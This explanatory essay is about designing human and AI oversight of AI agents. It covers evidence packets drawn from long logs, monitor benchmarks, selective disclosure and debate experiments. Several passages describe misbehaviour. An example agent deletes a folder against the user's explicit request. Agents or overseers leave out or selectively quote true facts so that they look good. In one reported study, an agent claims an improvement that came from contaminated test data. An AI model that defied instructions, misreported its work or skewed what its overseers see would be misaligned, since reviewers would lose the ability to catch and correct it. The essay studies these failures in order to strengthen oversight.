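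If the two exchange percentages, Alice hears 55%, works out Bob's clue, and arrives at 45%. If they exchange only "yes" and "no", Bob says "yes" whether his estimate is 85% or 55%, so Alice learns nothing and says "yes" again. With these numbers, exchanging verdicts leads to the wrong choice a quarter of the time.

Language models are not ideal reasoners, and the probabilities they state can be unreliable. Shi and colleagues also gave pairs of AI agents small mazes, with each agent able to see only half of the cells. For three of the four models tested, exchanging stated probabilities worked no better than naming the next move. They then used 100 other mazes to train a small program that corrected the stated probabilities, and the average success rate at least doubled for every model. Some of this gain came from avoiding moves up or left. The correct move was down or right 97% of the time,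 and for one model, a basic rule against the other two moves helped about as much as the trained correction.

When each agent instead received the other's full response, including its reasoning, almost no pair solved a maze. Yet one of the two models tested solved more than 85% of the mazes when it had the complete map. So an AI's account of its reasoning may not replace the evidence.

### Evidence only the human has

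What the reviewer knows may exist only in memory, or it may be hard to put in a form that a model can use, as when a doctor notices how patients react to touch (Collina et al., 2024).

Agarwal and colleagues ran a large experiment with radiologists that measured the value of the human's extra information. The first version of the study came out in July 2023 and used an image classifier from 2019, so the AI's accuracy is a poor guide to current systems. The findings about how people combine evidence are more likely to last.

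The current version of *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports on 227 professional radiologists who assessed past cases from a set of 324 patients. The radiologists always saw the chest X-ray, which was all the AI had. The researchers separately varied whether the radiologists also saw the AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, such as the treating doctor's notes and laboratory results.

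A patient's medical history can change what an image means. A cloudy area on an X-ray could be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has a persistent cough, the cause is probably pneumonia, but without a cough, cancer becomes more likely.

To measure accuracy, Agarwal and colleagues compared each assessment with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists who had both the X-ray and the history. The experts could be wrong, but many of these conditions have no definitive test. Seeing the clinical history reduced radiologists' average distance from this standard by 4%. Seeing the AI's predictions did not reduce it significantly, although the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

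Seeing the AI's predictions brought the radiologists' assessments 18% closer to those predictions. This helped when the AI was confident that a disease was absent but hurt when the AI was uncertain, and the two effects roughly canceled out.

To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula to the radiologists' estimates:

log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log(own odds)

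For an ideal reasoner, both b and d would be 1. The best estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so the radiologists gave the AI's prediction far too little weight. If the reviewer of the deleted folder used the same weights after hearing about the request, their estimate would rise from 0.6% to 2.8% instead of 18%.

The AI's predictions sometimes made the radiologists worse because of correlation neglect. The radiologists treated each prediction as if it were independent of what they had seen, even though the AI had looked at the same X-ray. Giving the AI too little weight does not explain the harm, because in theory someone who makes only that mistake still moves in the right direction, though not far enough, and benefits.

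Neglecting the overlap can even move an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain disease, and a radiologist who sees a shadow on the X-ray puts the chance at 50%. An AI that analyzed the same image gives 30%. The AI usually gives a higher number for shadows like this one, so its 30% is a reason for the radiologist to go below 50%. But if the radiologist neglects the overlap and only notices that 30% is more than 10%, they may take it as further evidence of the disease and go above 50%.

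In the experiment, seeing an AI prediction between 20% and 60% raised the radiologists' estimates on average, although Agarwal and colleagues calculated that it should have lowered them.

Given these mistakes, they calculate that most cases are best left either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. They caution that this may not apply to other kinds of AI assistance. The radiologists received only probabilities, with no indication of what the AI based them on. A reviewer who receives the relevant log line can at least check whether they already knew about it, though the experiment did not test whether this would prevent double counting.

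### When advice adds something new

The radiology results raise the more general question of when AI advice improves a person's decisions. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), the advice does harm when the loss from using it badly is larger than the value of what it adds to the person's own information.

Amin and colleagues model a person who completely ignores the overlap between the AI's information and their own, and so counts the shared information twice. If the overlap is small, the person still benefits from the AI's advice. If it is moderate, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse and a strong one makes them better. If it is large, it is always better for either the person or the AI to decide alone. The overlap stays roughly the same as the AI improves, provided it keeps drawing on the same pool of sources, so a better model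 does not remove the double counting.

This is a theoretical model, but it suggests that a team should value the AI's evidence by how much it adds to what the reviewer knows. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, offer a way to measure this. They ask how well an ideal decision-maker could do with only the human's decisions, and how much better with an extra piece of information:

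added value = best result with the decisions and the information − best result with the decisions alone

For the 10,000 deletions, suppose reviewers know only whether there is a ticket, and answer "acceptable" if there is one and "violation" if not. They are right in 9,050 cases. An ideal decision-maker who also knew about the requests would be right in 9,666, so the log adds 6.2 percentage points to accuracy.

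All of this gain comes from cases without a ticket. If there is a ticket, a violation remains unlikely even with a request, so the best verdict is still "acceptable", provided a wrong "violation" and a wrong "acceptable" are equally bad. The reviewer in the folder case should therefore raise their estimate but keep their verdict.

The same method can measure the value of the human's evidence. An overseer that knows only about requests is right in 9,540 cases, so the tickets add 1.3 points. A team could use such figures to decide whether to first improve the reviewers' packets or give the overseer access to the task tracker. In practice, the team would have to estimate them from past cases with known outcomes.

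In an online experiment, Guo and colleagues found that people improved more with an AI model that had more information to add to their own judgment. This supports choosing between models by how much information they add, alongside direct tests of which kinds of AI output help reviewers.

A new model has no track record from which to calculate its added value. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study whether a person can still use its advice to do better on average than they would without it, however good or bad the AI turns out to be. Their solution is for the person to find the part of the AI's estimate that they could not have predicted from their own, and move their own estimate slightly in that direction.

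For this to be safe, the person must be able to assume that the AI's estimates track the truth to at least some minimum degree. It also has to be true that the AI and the person do not tend to make the same errors. If they do, there is a limit to how closely related their errors may be:

γ < δ × s

Here γ is the highest plausible covariance between the AI's errors and the person's, δ is the lowest plausible covariance between the AI's estimates and the truth, and s is the share of the variation in the person's estimates that is noise. If δ is 0.4 and s is 0.5, γ must be below 0.2. If an expert's estimates contain little noise, γ must be lower for the advice to be safe to use, because there is less for the AI to correct.

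Byun and Wilder compared human and AI predictions on forecasting and social science questions and found that their errors were positively correlated. Telling the AI to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it. An overseer and a reviewer who both rely on the agent's summary would probably make correlated errors too. Different sources should help, as long as the two tell each other what those sources are.

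### What to ask the reviewer to write down

When reviewers record their verdicts before seeing the AI's, a form with room for only a verdict and a confidence level will miss most of their evidence. For the deleted folder, a better form could look like this:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What facts did you rely on? | A ticket approves deleting the folder |
| Where did each fact come from? | The team's task tracker; I opened the ticket myself |
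| Could the AI have used the same source? | No, it has no access to the tracker |
| What are the relevant dates, names and file paths? | Approved on May 3; names the folder "results" |
| How likely was a violation before you considered these facts? | 10% |
| How likely is it now? | 0.6% |
| What do you know that you can't document? | The developer usually deletes test data after a release |
| What else would you need to know? | Whether the developer later asked to keep the folder |

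The form includes questions about sources to prevent double counting. If the reviewer had heard about the ticket from the agent's summary, which the overseer had also read, the team should count it only once. Reviewers should include dates and paths even if these did not affect their estimates, because they may matter only in combination with something in the log. For example, the overseer can use the ticket's date to check whether the request came later.

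The two estimates show how much weight the reviewer gives to the evidence as a whole. Here the odds fall from 1/9 to 1/162, a factor of 18. People will find such numbers hard to judge, and the result depends heavily on them. If the true factor is 6, the pooled chance of a violation is 40% instead of 18%, and if it is 54, the chance is 7%. So if the team can settle the case by comparing the ticket with the request, it should do that before refining the numbers.

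Estimates are more useful for knowledge that nobody can check directly, such as what the reviewer knows about the developer's habits. The reviewer may be unable to prove what those habits are or explain exactly why they matter. The team can still compare the reviewer's past estimates with cases it later settled and correct for any consistent bias, much as Shi and colleagues corrected their AI agents' probabilities.

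## Choosing what to show from a long record

If each side holds one decisive fact, they can exchange them. But an AI overseer that has read a whole log first has to find the facts worth passing on, because the reviewer has no time for the rest. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used the logs of 100 real sessions between programmers and coding agents. The logs averaged about 54,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or roughly 40,000 words, which would take almost three hours to read. The longest was six times the average length.

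Whoever builds the evidence packet can sway the verdict without including anything false. If an overseer took only the request to keep the folder from the log of the deleted folder, the reviewer would probably lean toward "violation". Suppose the log also records that the developer told the agent to remove everything the test created, and that the agent listed the folder's contents before deleting it. A packet with only those two items would make the deletion look careful and legitimate.

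### What an evidence packet needs

For the folder, a packet that the reviewer can check might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact text | Developer: "Keep the results folder, I still need it." Agent's command: delete "results" and everything in it |
| Location | Request: step 6, May 6, 9:12. Deletion: step 391, May 6, 14:40 |
| Requirement it bears on | The agent must follow explicit instructions from the user |
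| Evidence pointing the other way | Step 1: the developer asks the agent to remove everything the test created. Step 389: a listing shows that most files in the folder came from the test |
| Limits of the search | Searched all 400 steps for later messages about the folder and found none. Did not search the task tracker (no access), other sessions or the contents of the deleted files |

The exact text matters because a paraphrase such as "the user wanted to keep some data" wouldn't show which folder the developer meant. Software can also match exact text against the log. The location lets the reviewer open the surrounding steps. The date is especially useful here because the reviewer knows the ticket dates from May 3 and can see that, in this version of the example, the request is newer than the ticket.

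The reviewer can see from the requirement which question the evidence should answer. Without an entry for contrary evidence, the reviewer can't tell whether the overseer found none or never looked. The last field shows that the overseer doesn't know about the ticket.

The hardest entry to check is the claim that no later message mentions the folder. It concerns all 400 steps, so no quotation can prove it. A text search for the folder's name would catch many such messages, but it would miss one that refers to the folder without naming it, such as "you can delete that now".

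### Testing whether an AI finds the right items

Sun and colleagues built a benchmark, AgentMonBench, to measure how well AI overseers find decisions that a user should check, along with the evidence for them. It has three test sets of 100 software cases each.

SpecGAP starts from software projects with detailed documents describing what each program should do. The researchers deleted about five requirements from each document, 484 in total, and left the code unchanged. The overseer has to find behavior that is still in the code but no longer in the document, and write a question about it for the user. AI models used two independent methods to find the code that implements each deleted requirement. Human reviewers then chose the better result or wrote their own.

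SilentSwap instead keeps the document complete and adds five small code changes to each project that contradict it. The overseer has to find these changes. The project's existing tests still pass, but each change has a special test that passes on the original code and fails on the changed code. The researchers ran each special test with and without the other four changes to confirm that it detected only the intended one.

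FeedbackTrace uses the 100 real sessions. In each, the user eventually objected to a decision the agent had made. The researchers cut the log just before the objection and asked the overseer to identify that decision and cite one or two log entries as evidence. An AI model drafted the reference answers. People then corrected them, choosing different evidence in 36 of the 100 sessions.

Two human reviewers agreed on 92% to 94% of the reference answers in each set. FeedbackTrace is the closest to the folder case, but like other test sets built from what people found, it can't include decisions that no user noticed.

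### Organizing a log without a language model

Sun and colleagues also propose a way to prepare the record before the overseer reads it, which they call the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph. An ordinary program builds the graph by fixed rules, without a language model, so it cannot invent or reword evidence. For a log, the procedure works as follows:

1. The program cuts the log into units. A unit is either a paragraph written by the agent or a tool call together with its result. Each unit keeps its original text, an identifier and its position.
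2. It groups units into "behaviors", which combine what the user asked for, what the agent did and what the agent reported. To find out what belongs together, it uses explicit links in the log, such as replies, run identifiers and the names of objects.
3. It groups behaviors into tasks, and links each task to the next one and to any earlier task that it explicitly mentions.
4. The overseer reads the log task by task, with the latest task marked as current and the others as history.
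5. It writes down one decision, the effect of that decision and what the user should confirm, and cites one or two units.

For code, a behavior consists of a condition, an operation and a result. The program groups behaviors by function and links functions that call each other or pass data. It then ranks the files by how well they match the document, and the overseer picks some to read. For these files, the program returns the functions that match the document, plus any functions directly linked to them. The overseer can search and read again for several rounds before it answers.

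So the graph helps select evidence from code, but it mostly just rearranges evidence from logs. It might place the request to keep the folder next to the deletion, 385 steps away, if the rules match the folder's name in both. But the graph leaves out user messages that have no linked action or reply, and if the developer's request were one of these, the overseer would never see it.

### What the graph improved

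Sun and colleagues gave eight models either the plain record or the graph. Four of their measures, all from 0 to 1, are useful here:

- The code location score (SilentSwap) measures how closely the lines the overseer named overlap with the changed lines. A wrong file or function scores zero.
- The decision score (FeedbackTrace) is 1 if the overseer described the same decision as the reference answer, 0.5 if it got part of it and 0 otherwise. Two other AI models judge this.
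- The evidence score (FeedbackTrace) is 1 if the cited entries directly prove everything in the reference answer, 0.5 if their support is incomplete or indirect, and 0 if they give none. The same two models judge this.
- The hit rate (FeedbackTrace) is the share of sessions in which the overseer cited at least one log entry from the reference answer.

The table gives each score with the plain record and then with the graph:

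| Overseer | Code location | Decision | Evidence | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.417 → 0.623 | 0.513 → 0.508 | 0.588 → 0.565 | 0.54 → 0.58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.464 → 0.671 | 0.480 → 0.493 | 0.533 → 0.585 | 0.55 → 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.294 → 0.425 | 0.378 → 0.480 | 0.450 → 0.573 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.555 → 0.681 | 0.420 → 0.505 | 0.518 → 0.598 | 0.55 → 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.288 → 0.408 | 0.258 → 0.280 | 0.345 → 0.365 | 0.34 → 0.37 |

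The hit rate rose for all eight models, by 3 to 12 sessions out of 100. A gain of three sessions could easily be chance for a single model, but chance is a less likely explanation when all eight improved. GPT-5.6 Terra cited a correct log entry more often with the graph, yet its decision and evidence scores fell slightly. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash found the right code in SpecGAP a little more often, but its questions about the missing requirements got worse.

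Even the best hit rate was only 0.61. Six of the models ran with their reasoning mode off and the other two with it set low, so they may do better with more reasoning. For three models that Sun and colleagues examined more closely, the average hit rate with the plain log fell from 0.67 on the shortest third of the logs to 0.42 on the longest third. The graph raised the average on the longest third to 0.53.

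Rearranging a log does not seem to be enough alone. When Sun and colleagues kept the tasks but no longer grouped requests, actions and reports into behaviors, all three models' evidence scores dropped. Subtracting each drop from the model's score with the full graph gives a result slightly below its score with the plain log.

In the main FeedbackTrace test, every log contains a decision worth raising, and the overseer's instructions state this. Sun and colleagues therefore ran a separate test in which half of the 100 sessions contained no such decision. With the graph, GPT-5.6 Luna raised an alarm in 94% of the sessions with such a decision and 84% of those without one. GLM-5.3 raised an alarm in 54% and 16%, respectively. A team using Luna would send its reviewers a packet for nearly every session, while one using GLM-5.3 would miss almost half of the important decisions.

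Better selection would fix only some of the errors. With the graph, the model could see the necessary code in between 69% and 81% of its failures on the two code sets, according to one of the two AI judges. In FeedbackTrace, the relevant log entries were visible in every failed case.

Sun and colleagues did not measure whether human reviewers judge more accurately with the graph. People checked the reference answers, but the benchmark scores only the models. The evidence about practical use comes from five research tasks, each of which Codex performed once with a review tool based on the graph and once without it. In one, Codex tested a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) and got its best score by adding 80 training examples. With the tool, it noticed that eight of these were altered copies of examples from the data used for testing, told the user and kept the original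 version. Without the tool, it reported an improvement. The five cases show how such a tool could help, but not how often it would.

### Does having to quote evidence improve the verdict?

If a packet is to include exact text, the overseer has to quote its evidence. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed results on whether quoting makes an overseer more careful. The benchmark contains 1,505 tasks, each with one response that contains misbehavior and one that doesn't. The misbehavior includes writing insecure code, agreeing with a wrong answer suggested in the prompt, and exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored.

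The models judged whether each response contained misbehavior, both with and without a requirement to quote exact passages as evidence for any they reported. The table shows the results for four models, first without this requirement and then with it. A miss is misbehavior that the model failed to flag, and a false alarm is a good response that it flagged. The benchmark has equal numbers of good and bad responses, so accuracy is approximately 100% minus the average of the miss and false alarm rates.

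| Model | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36% → 25% | 32% → 50% | 66% → 63% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% → 13% | 41% → 53% | 71% → 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% → 7% | 36% → 58% | 75% → 68% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% → 20% | 39% → 36% | 66% → 72% |

All four models missed less misbehavior overall when they had to quote, but three of them raised so many more false alarms that their accuracy fell. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model searching for a quote reads too much into harmless passages. They also note that some misbehavior, such as reasoning that gradually shifts toward the user's opinion, may not appear in any single passage. DeepSeek-V3 missed slightly more cases of agreement with wrong answers when it had to quote (37% instead of 33%).

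The comparison does not isolate the effect of quoting, because the longer instructions also told the model to look for "any misbehavior or misbehavior-driven features", name a category and rate the severity. These additions could have caused some of the false alarms. All four models are also old now.

Dropping quotations for this reason would be a mistake, since they let a reviewer check the alarm. A reviewer may need only a minute to dismiss a false alarm that includes a quotation, but could have to search the whole log if there isn't one. AutoMonitor-Bench scores only the yes-or-no answer, so it can't show whether this benefit outweighs the extra alarms. A team could also ask for the verdict first and the quotations in a separate step, and measure whether this avoids the extra alarms.

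### Readers who ask why they see these items

The effect of a packet also depends on how the reviewer interprets what is missing from it. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, study this with a mathematical model. An algorithm sees all the facts about a case, X, and shows the reader a small set of them, I. The contents of this set are X_I, and the rule by which the algorithm chooses is σ. Guo and Spiess compare two kinds of readers:

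Takes the items at face value: P(X | X_I)

Also asks why the algorithm chose them: P(X | X_I, σ(X) = I)

The first reader updates only on the facts shown, while the second also knows the selection rule and takes into account that it led to only these items.

Suppose developers later withdraw 20% of requests to keep a folder. A packet quotes one such request and mentions no withdrawal. The face-value reader puts the chance of a withdrawal at 20%. The second reader knows that the overseer always includes a withdrawal if there is one, and so puts the chance at zero.

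The best selection for one reader can be a bad one for another. In an example adapted from Guo and Spiess, a case consists of two numbers. The first is 0 or 1, the second is 0 or 9, and all four combinations are equally likely. The algorithm can show only one of them, and the reader has to guess both, with squared error as the penalty.

Suppose the algorithm shows the first number if the sum of the two is odd, and the second number if it is even. A reader who knows this rule can always work out the hidden number. For example, if the first number is shown and is 1, the sum must be odd, so the second number is 0. The face-value reader can only guess the hidden number's average. The squared error is 4.5² = 20.25 when the second number is hidden and 0.5² = 0.25 when the first is hidden, for an average of 10.25.

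If the algorithm instead always shows the second number, the face-value reader's penalty falls to 0.25, the lowest possible for that reader, but the other reader's penalty rises from 0 to 0.25. If both numbers can be 0 or 9, always showing the same one gives the other reader a penalty of 20.25, although a cleverer rule would again reduce it to 0.

A packet designed for face-value readers is the safer choice if a team doesn't know how its reviewers think, because a reader who correctly interprets the selection rule does at least as well with any given selection as a face-value reader. Such a packet is also easier to design. If it can hold only a few items, a program can try every combination and pick the best one for a face-value reader. Guo and Spiess prove that finding the best selection for a reader who interprets the rule is NP-hard, even if the algorithm may show only one item, so no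 known method can do it efficiently in general.

This is another reason to state the limits of the search in the packet. If the overseer writes "searched all 400 steps for a withdrawal and found none", the reviewer doesn't have to infer this from the absence of one in the packet.

### Why ten facts can beat 43

Guo and Spiess also tested selection on survey data about 1,521 homes in the Minneapolis area. A simulated face-value reader had to estimate each home's value and 43 other features, such as its size and number of bathrooms. The algorithm could reveal some of the 43 features but never the value. Errors about the value made up half of the loss, and errors about the other features the rest. The loss is scaled so that it equals 1 for a reader who sees nothing.

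| What the reader sees | Loss |
|---|---|
| The same ten features for every home | 0.385 |
| One feature chosen for each home | 0.392 |
| Ten features chosen for each home | 0.160 |
| All 43 features | 0.236 |

One feature chosen for the particular home was almost as useful as a good fixed list of ten. Ten features chosen this way were better than all 43, even though a reader who sees all 43 makes no errors about them. When the algorithm could show any number of features, it typically showed 25, and the loss fell to 0.132.

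True facts can make an estimate worse if the case is unusual. If a small house is expensive for a reason the survey didn't record, every further fact that is typical of cheap houses moves the reader's estimate further from the house's actual value. The algorithm could leave out such facts because it knew each home's actual value and tested every candidate feature against it.

An AI overseer doesn't know the correct answer, so it can only choose items that lead the reviewer toward the verdict it believes is right. If that verdict is wrong, skillful selection will make the reviewer wrong too. Guo and Spiess also tried a rule that does not use the home's value and shows the ten features on which the home differs most from the average. Its loss was 0.460, worse than the fixed list's. The rule ignores how the features relate to each other, so a better one may exist. But the housing result is weak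 evidence that a short packet from an AI overseer will beat the full record.

### When the selector has its own aims

Guo and Spiess assume that the algorithm is designed to help the reader reach the right answer. They note that an algorithm with a different objective could still deceive the reader by leaving out the most relevant facts, even if it can't change any. In the housing method, for example, the algorithm could test each feature against a false value instead of the actual one, and so find the true facts that would lead the reader to the false value.

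In oversight, an agent that summarizes its own work may have such an aim because it benefits from looking good. An overseer may have one too if it earns a higher score whenever the reviewer confirms its verdict. In the folder case, suppose the developer later withdrew the request and the overseer leaves this out. The face-value reader still puts the chance of a withdrawal at 20%. The reader who trusts the overseer to mention any withdrawal puts it at zero, which is further from the truth. Asking why the selector chose these items helps only if the reader knows how it really chooses.

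Bull and Watson (2018) find in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation* that true evidence can mislead a court if the party presenting it has private information that is strong compared with what the evidence shows at face value. An overseer that has read 400 steps and discloses one line could easily be in this position.

A large packet is not necessarily safer. According to *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022), a party that wants to exaggerate does well to present plenty of data that looks as it would if the exaggerated claim were true. The reader learns less if they can't check how much data the other side had or whether it left something out. Software should therefore record which parts of the log the overseer opened, so that the entry about the limits of the search doesn't depend on the overseer's word.

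People do not always fully correct for selection on their own. In an experiment reported in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026), a sender saw up to 50 noisy signals about an unknown number and could show a receiver at most one or three of them. The sender wanted the receiver's guess to be high, and the receiver wanted it to be accurate. Receivers knew how many signals were available and became more skeptical when there were more to choose from, but they still guessed too high. In another laboratory experiment, reported in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, receivers failed to become more skeptical about what the sender had not disclosed.

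Real reviewers are thus probably somewhere between the two readers in the model. Farina and colleagues also conclude that requiring a fixed number of items has little effect when there are many to choose from, because the selector can fill every place with favorable ones. If only 10% of the steps in a 400-step log show a careful agent, the selector still has 40 steps to choose from when filling a packet.

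### Random samples, fixed lists and a second selector

A random sample of the log avoids this kind of selection, but it is likely to miss a single decisive line. If the reviewer sees 20 random steps out of 400, there is a 5% chance that they include the request to keep the folder. A sample works much better for problems that occur often. If the agent was careless in 40 of the 400 steps, 20 random steps will include at least one careless one about 88% of the time. Adding a few random steps to the chosen ones would therefore show the reviewer whether the packet is typical of the log.

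Random checks can also cover whole packets. Someone reads the full record of some randomly chosen cases and notes whether the overseer left out anything important. If the overseer leaves out something important in 5% of cases, a check of 100 has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one example, provided the reader recognizes the omission. Such a check takes a lot of time when each log takes hours to read.

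Another option is a fixed list of items that every packet must contain, such as each user message that names a file or folder the agent later deleted. Ordinary software can collect these without the overseer, and this rule would have found the request in the case of the deleted folder. The fixed list in the housing exercise was much worse than a selection made with knowledge of the answer, but a selector with its own aims can't manipulate it. The face-value reader and the more suspicious one also reach the same conclusion from it, since the choice of items reveals nothing about the case. A sensible packet could combine a fixed list with the overseer's own choices and mark which is which.

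A team could also add a second selector with the opposite aim. Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, analyze when this gives an accurate impression to a reader who takes everything shown at face value and averages it. In their example, applied to a log, each of 100 steps gets a score for how careful the agent was. One step in five scores 9 and the others score 4, so the true average is 5. One selector aims to make the agent look careful and the other aims to make it look careless. Each controls 50 steps, of which 10 score 9 and 40 score 4.

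If each selector may present its three best items, the reader sees three 9s and three 4s:

(3 × 9 + 3 × 4) / 6 = 6.5

The agent looks better than it was, because the rare good steps take up as much space as the common bad ones. Now suppose that every step has its own place in the packet, which stays empty if the selector withholds that step. The first selector shows its ten 9s, and the second shows its forty 4s:

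(10 × 9 + 40 × 4) / 50 = 5

So giving both sides the same number of items doesn't guarantee a fair picture. In Cao and Sun's model, the correction works if neither side can shift unused space to its favorite items and both sides control similar evidence. Splitting the steps at random would make the two halves similar on average.

This arrangement suits questions about the agent's general conduct but not the folder case, where a single line matters. If the request were among the steps controlled by the selector assigned to make the agent look careful, the reviewer would never see it. When a single fact could decide the question, both selectors should be able to search the whole log and show the reviewer anything they find.

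A second selector can also do harm if it only casts doubt. Fluet and Lanzi, in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, model a court in which each side may try to show that the other has withheld relevant information. Without suitable safeguards, this makes the court's decisions worse. One possible safeguard is to require a selector that alleges an omission to point to the missing item in the log. If it suspects the evidence is somewhere neither selector can search, such as the task tracker, it can tell the reviewer where to look.

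## Judging from verified quotes when the source stays closed

A reviewer who doubts an item in an evidence packet can normally open the surrounding steps of the log. But sometimes the record is confidential or far too long to search, and the reviewer has to rely on the AI systems' arguments and the passages they quote. An AI could invent a quotation, but ordinary software can catch that.

### How software checks a quotation

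Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used a simple procedure:

1. The AI puts each quotation between two tags.
2. Software converts the quotation and the source to lower case and removes the punctuation.
3. It searches the source for the quotation as one unbroken string.
4. It labels the quotation "verified" if it finds the string and "unverified" if it doesn't.
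5. The judge sees the labels, along with an instruction to trust only verified quotes.

The software ignores quotations without tags, so the judge should treat those as unverified too. An unverified quotation isn't necessarily a fabrication. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes similar work in which a strict check also failed quotations with harmless copying errors. A team could return failed quotations to the AI for correction before the judge sees them.

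A match proves that the source contains these words in this order. In the case of the deleted folder, all of these invented quotations would pass:

| Verified quotation | What the log shows |
|---|---|
| "delete the results folder" | The developer wrote "Don't delete the results folder" |
| "Delete the results folder." | The agent asked "Delete the results folder?" and got no answer |
| "I have backed up all the files." | The agent wrote this but made no backup |
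| "Keep the results folder, I still need it." | The developer withdrew the request 200 steps later |
| "Be careful with my data." | The developer was talking about a different folder |

Software can prevent the first two problems by always showing the complete message, with its punctuation, its author and its step number. The agent's false claim about a backup is harder, because the judge needs evidence of what the agent did. The withdrawn request is harder still, because the AI misleads by leaving something out.

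Omissions are difficult to confirm even with the source available. *One note in three* (2026) examined medical notes written by AI from recorded consultations. A verification panel confirmed 97 of 395 suspected fabrications (25%) but only 78 of 1,284 suspected omissions (6%). Many of the suspected omissions may not have been real errors. But confirming an omission also requires judging whether the note should have included a fact, whereas a checker can look for a suspected fabrication in the transcript.

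### Early experiments with hidden stories

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers tested how well people judge from quotations, using models that are now long out of date. The researchers mostly used QuALITY, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions about texts of around 5,000 words, many of them old science fiction stories. Judges can't know the answers beforehand, and the researchers can check every verdict against a known answer.

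The first of these studies, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), came from New York University. The researchers hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about stories. Each argument came with one to three quotations from the story. The 194 judges chose between two answers and had 90 seconds with the material. All of them could open the story. Some also saw the quotations, and others saw both the quotations and the arguments.

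On about half of the questions, judges with only the story were right 68.0% of the time. Adding quotations raised this to 73.3%, but adding arguments as well lowered it to 71.7%. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions. Each extra quotation for an answer raised the share of judges choosing it by 2.8 percentage points, or 4.2 points when they also saw arguments. Judges can therefore give weight to the number of verified quotes, which a dishonest AI can easily increase.

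The arguments might have failed because neither writer answered the other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore added counter-arguments, used the 16 best judges from a pilot, and allowed five minutes per judgment. Judges were right 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations, 72.8% with arguments, and 72.2% with counter-arguments. The differences were not statistically significant.

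The original rules rewarded judges for answering if they were at least 60% sure. Under those rules, judges who read the first arguments answered wrongly 20.4% of the time, compared with 17.1% for those who saw only quotations. When Parrish and colleagues raised the threshold to 75%, wrong answers fell to 13.3% with the arguments and 13.7% with quotations alone, and about a quarter of the responses became abstentions. So a "cannot tell" option also limits the damage from misleading arguments, if judges have a reason to use it.

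### Debate compared with a single adviser

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges saw only what the debaters wrote and quoted from the source. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations. Judges asked questions and decided when to end the debate, with a small penalty for each extra round. The 19 participants included 12 students from a university debate team.

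For comparison, some judges heard from only one adviser, a setup called consultancy. The adviser argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time, and had twice as much space per turn as a debater. Michael and colleagues collected 413 sessions, including 154 debates and 96 consultancies argued by people. Judges were right in 84% of these debates and 74% of these consultancies (p = 0.04). The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the researchers added consultancy partway through and the participants changed over time.

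Judges did better in the debates than in the consultancies even though they saw less of the story (3.5% on average, against 5.8%), so the advantage of debate can't come entirely from more quotations. An opponent can supply a passage the other side would rather hide, and can point out when a claim doesn't follow from its quotation. Dishonest human advisers fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the wrong verdicts after consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest adviser.

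In a debate, the honest side may choose its evidence badly. This contributed to 46% of the wrong verdicts after human debates. In another 25%, the judge stopped after one round, before either side could respond to the other's claims.

Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4 as debater and as adviser, and found no advantage for debate. Judges were right 78% of the time with two AI debaters and 80% with one AI adviser. GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations.

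Khan and colleagues got better results from AI debaters a year later. They had GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds, and their transcripts had the same word limit as transcripts from a single adviser. In the main test, 21 people gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. The table compares the results with Michael and colleagues' results. The "no help" judges saw only the question and the two answers.

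| Experiment | Arguing | Judging | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | – | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | AI | People | – | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI | AI | 48% | 54% | 76% |

An AI judge that could read the whole story was right about 92% of the time, so debate closed most but not all of the gap. Selecting more persuasive arguments made AI judges more accurate in debates but less accurate with a single adviser. Human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters.

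The errors resembled those in the human debates. Poor quotations from the side with the right answer contributed to 67% of wrong verdicts after debates. With a single adviser, 74% of wrong verdicts involved a failure to extract key evidence. If a judge asks the adviser for a passage that supports the other answer and gets none, the judge cannot tell whether the adviser is being honest or hiding one.

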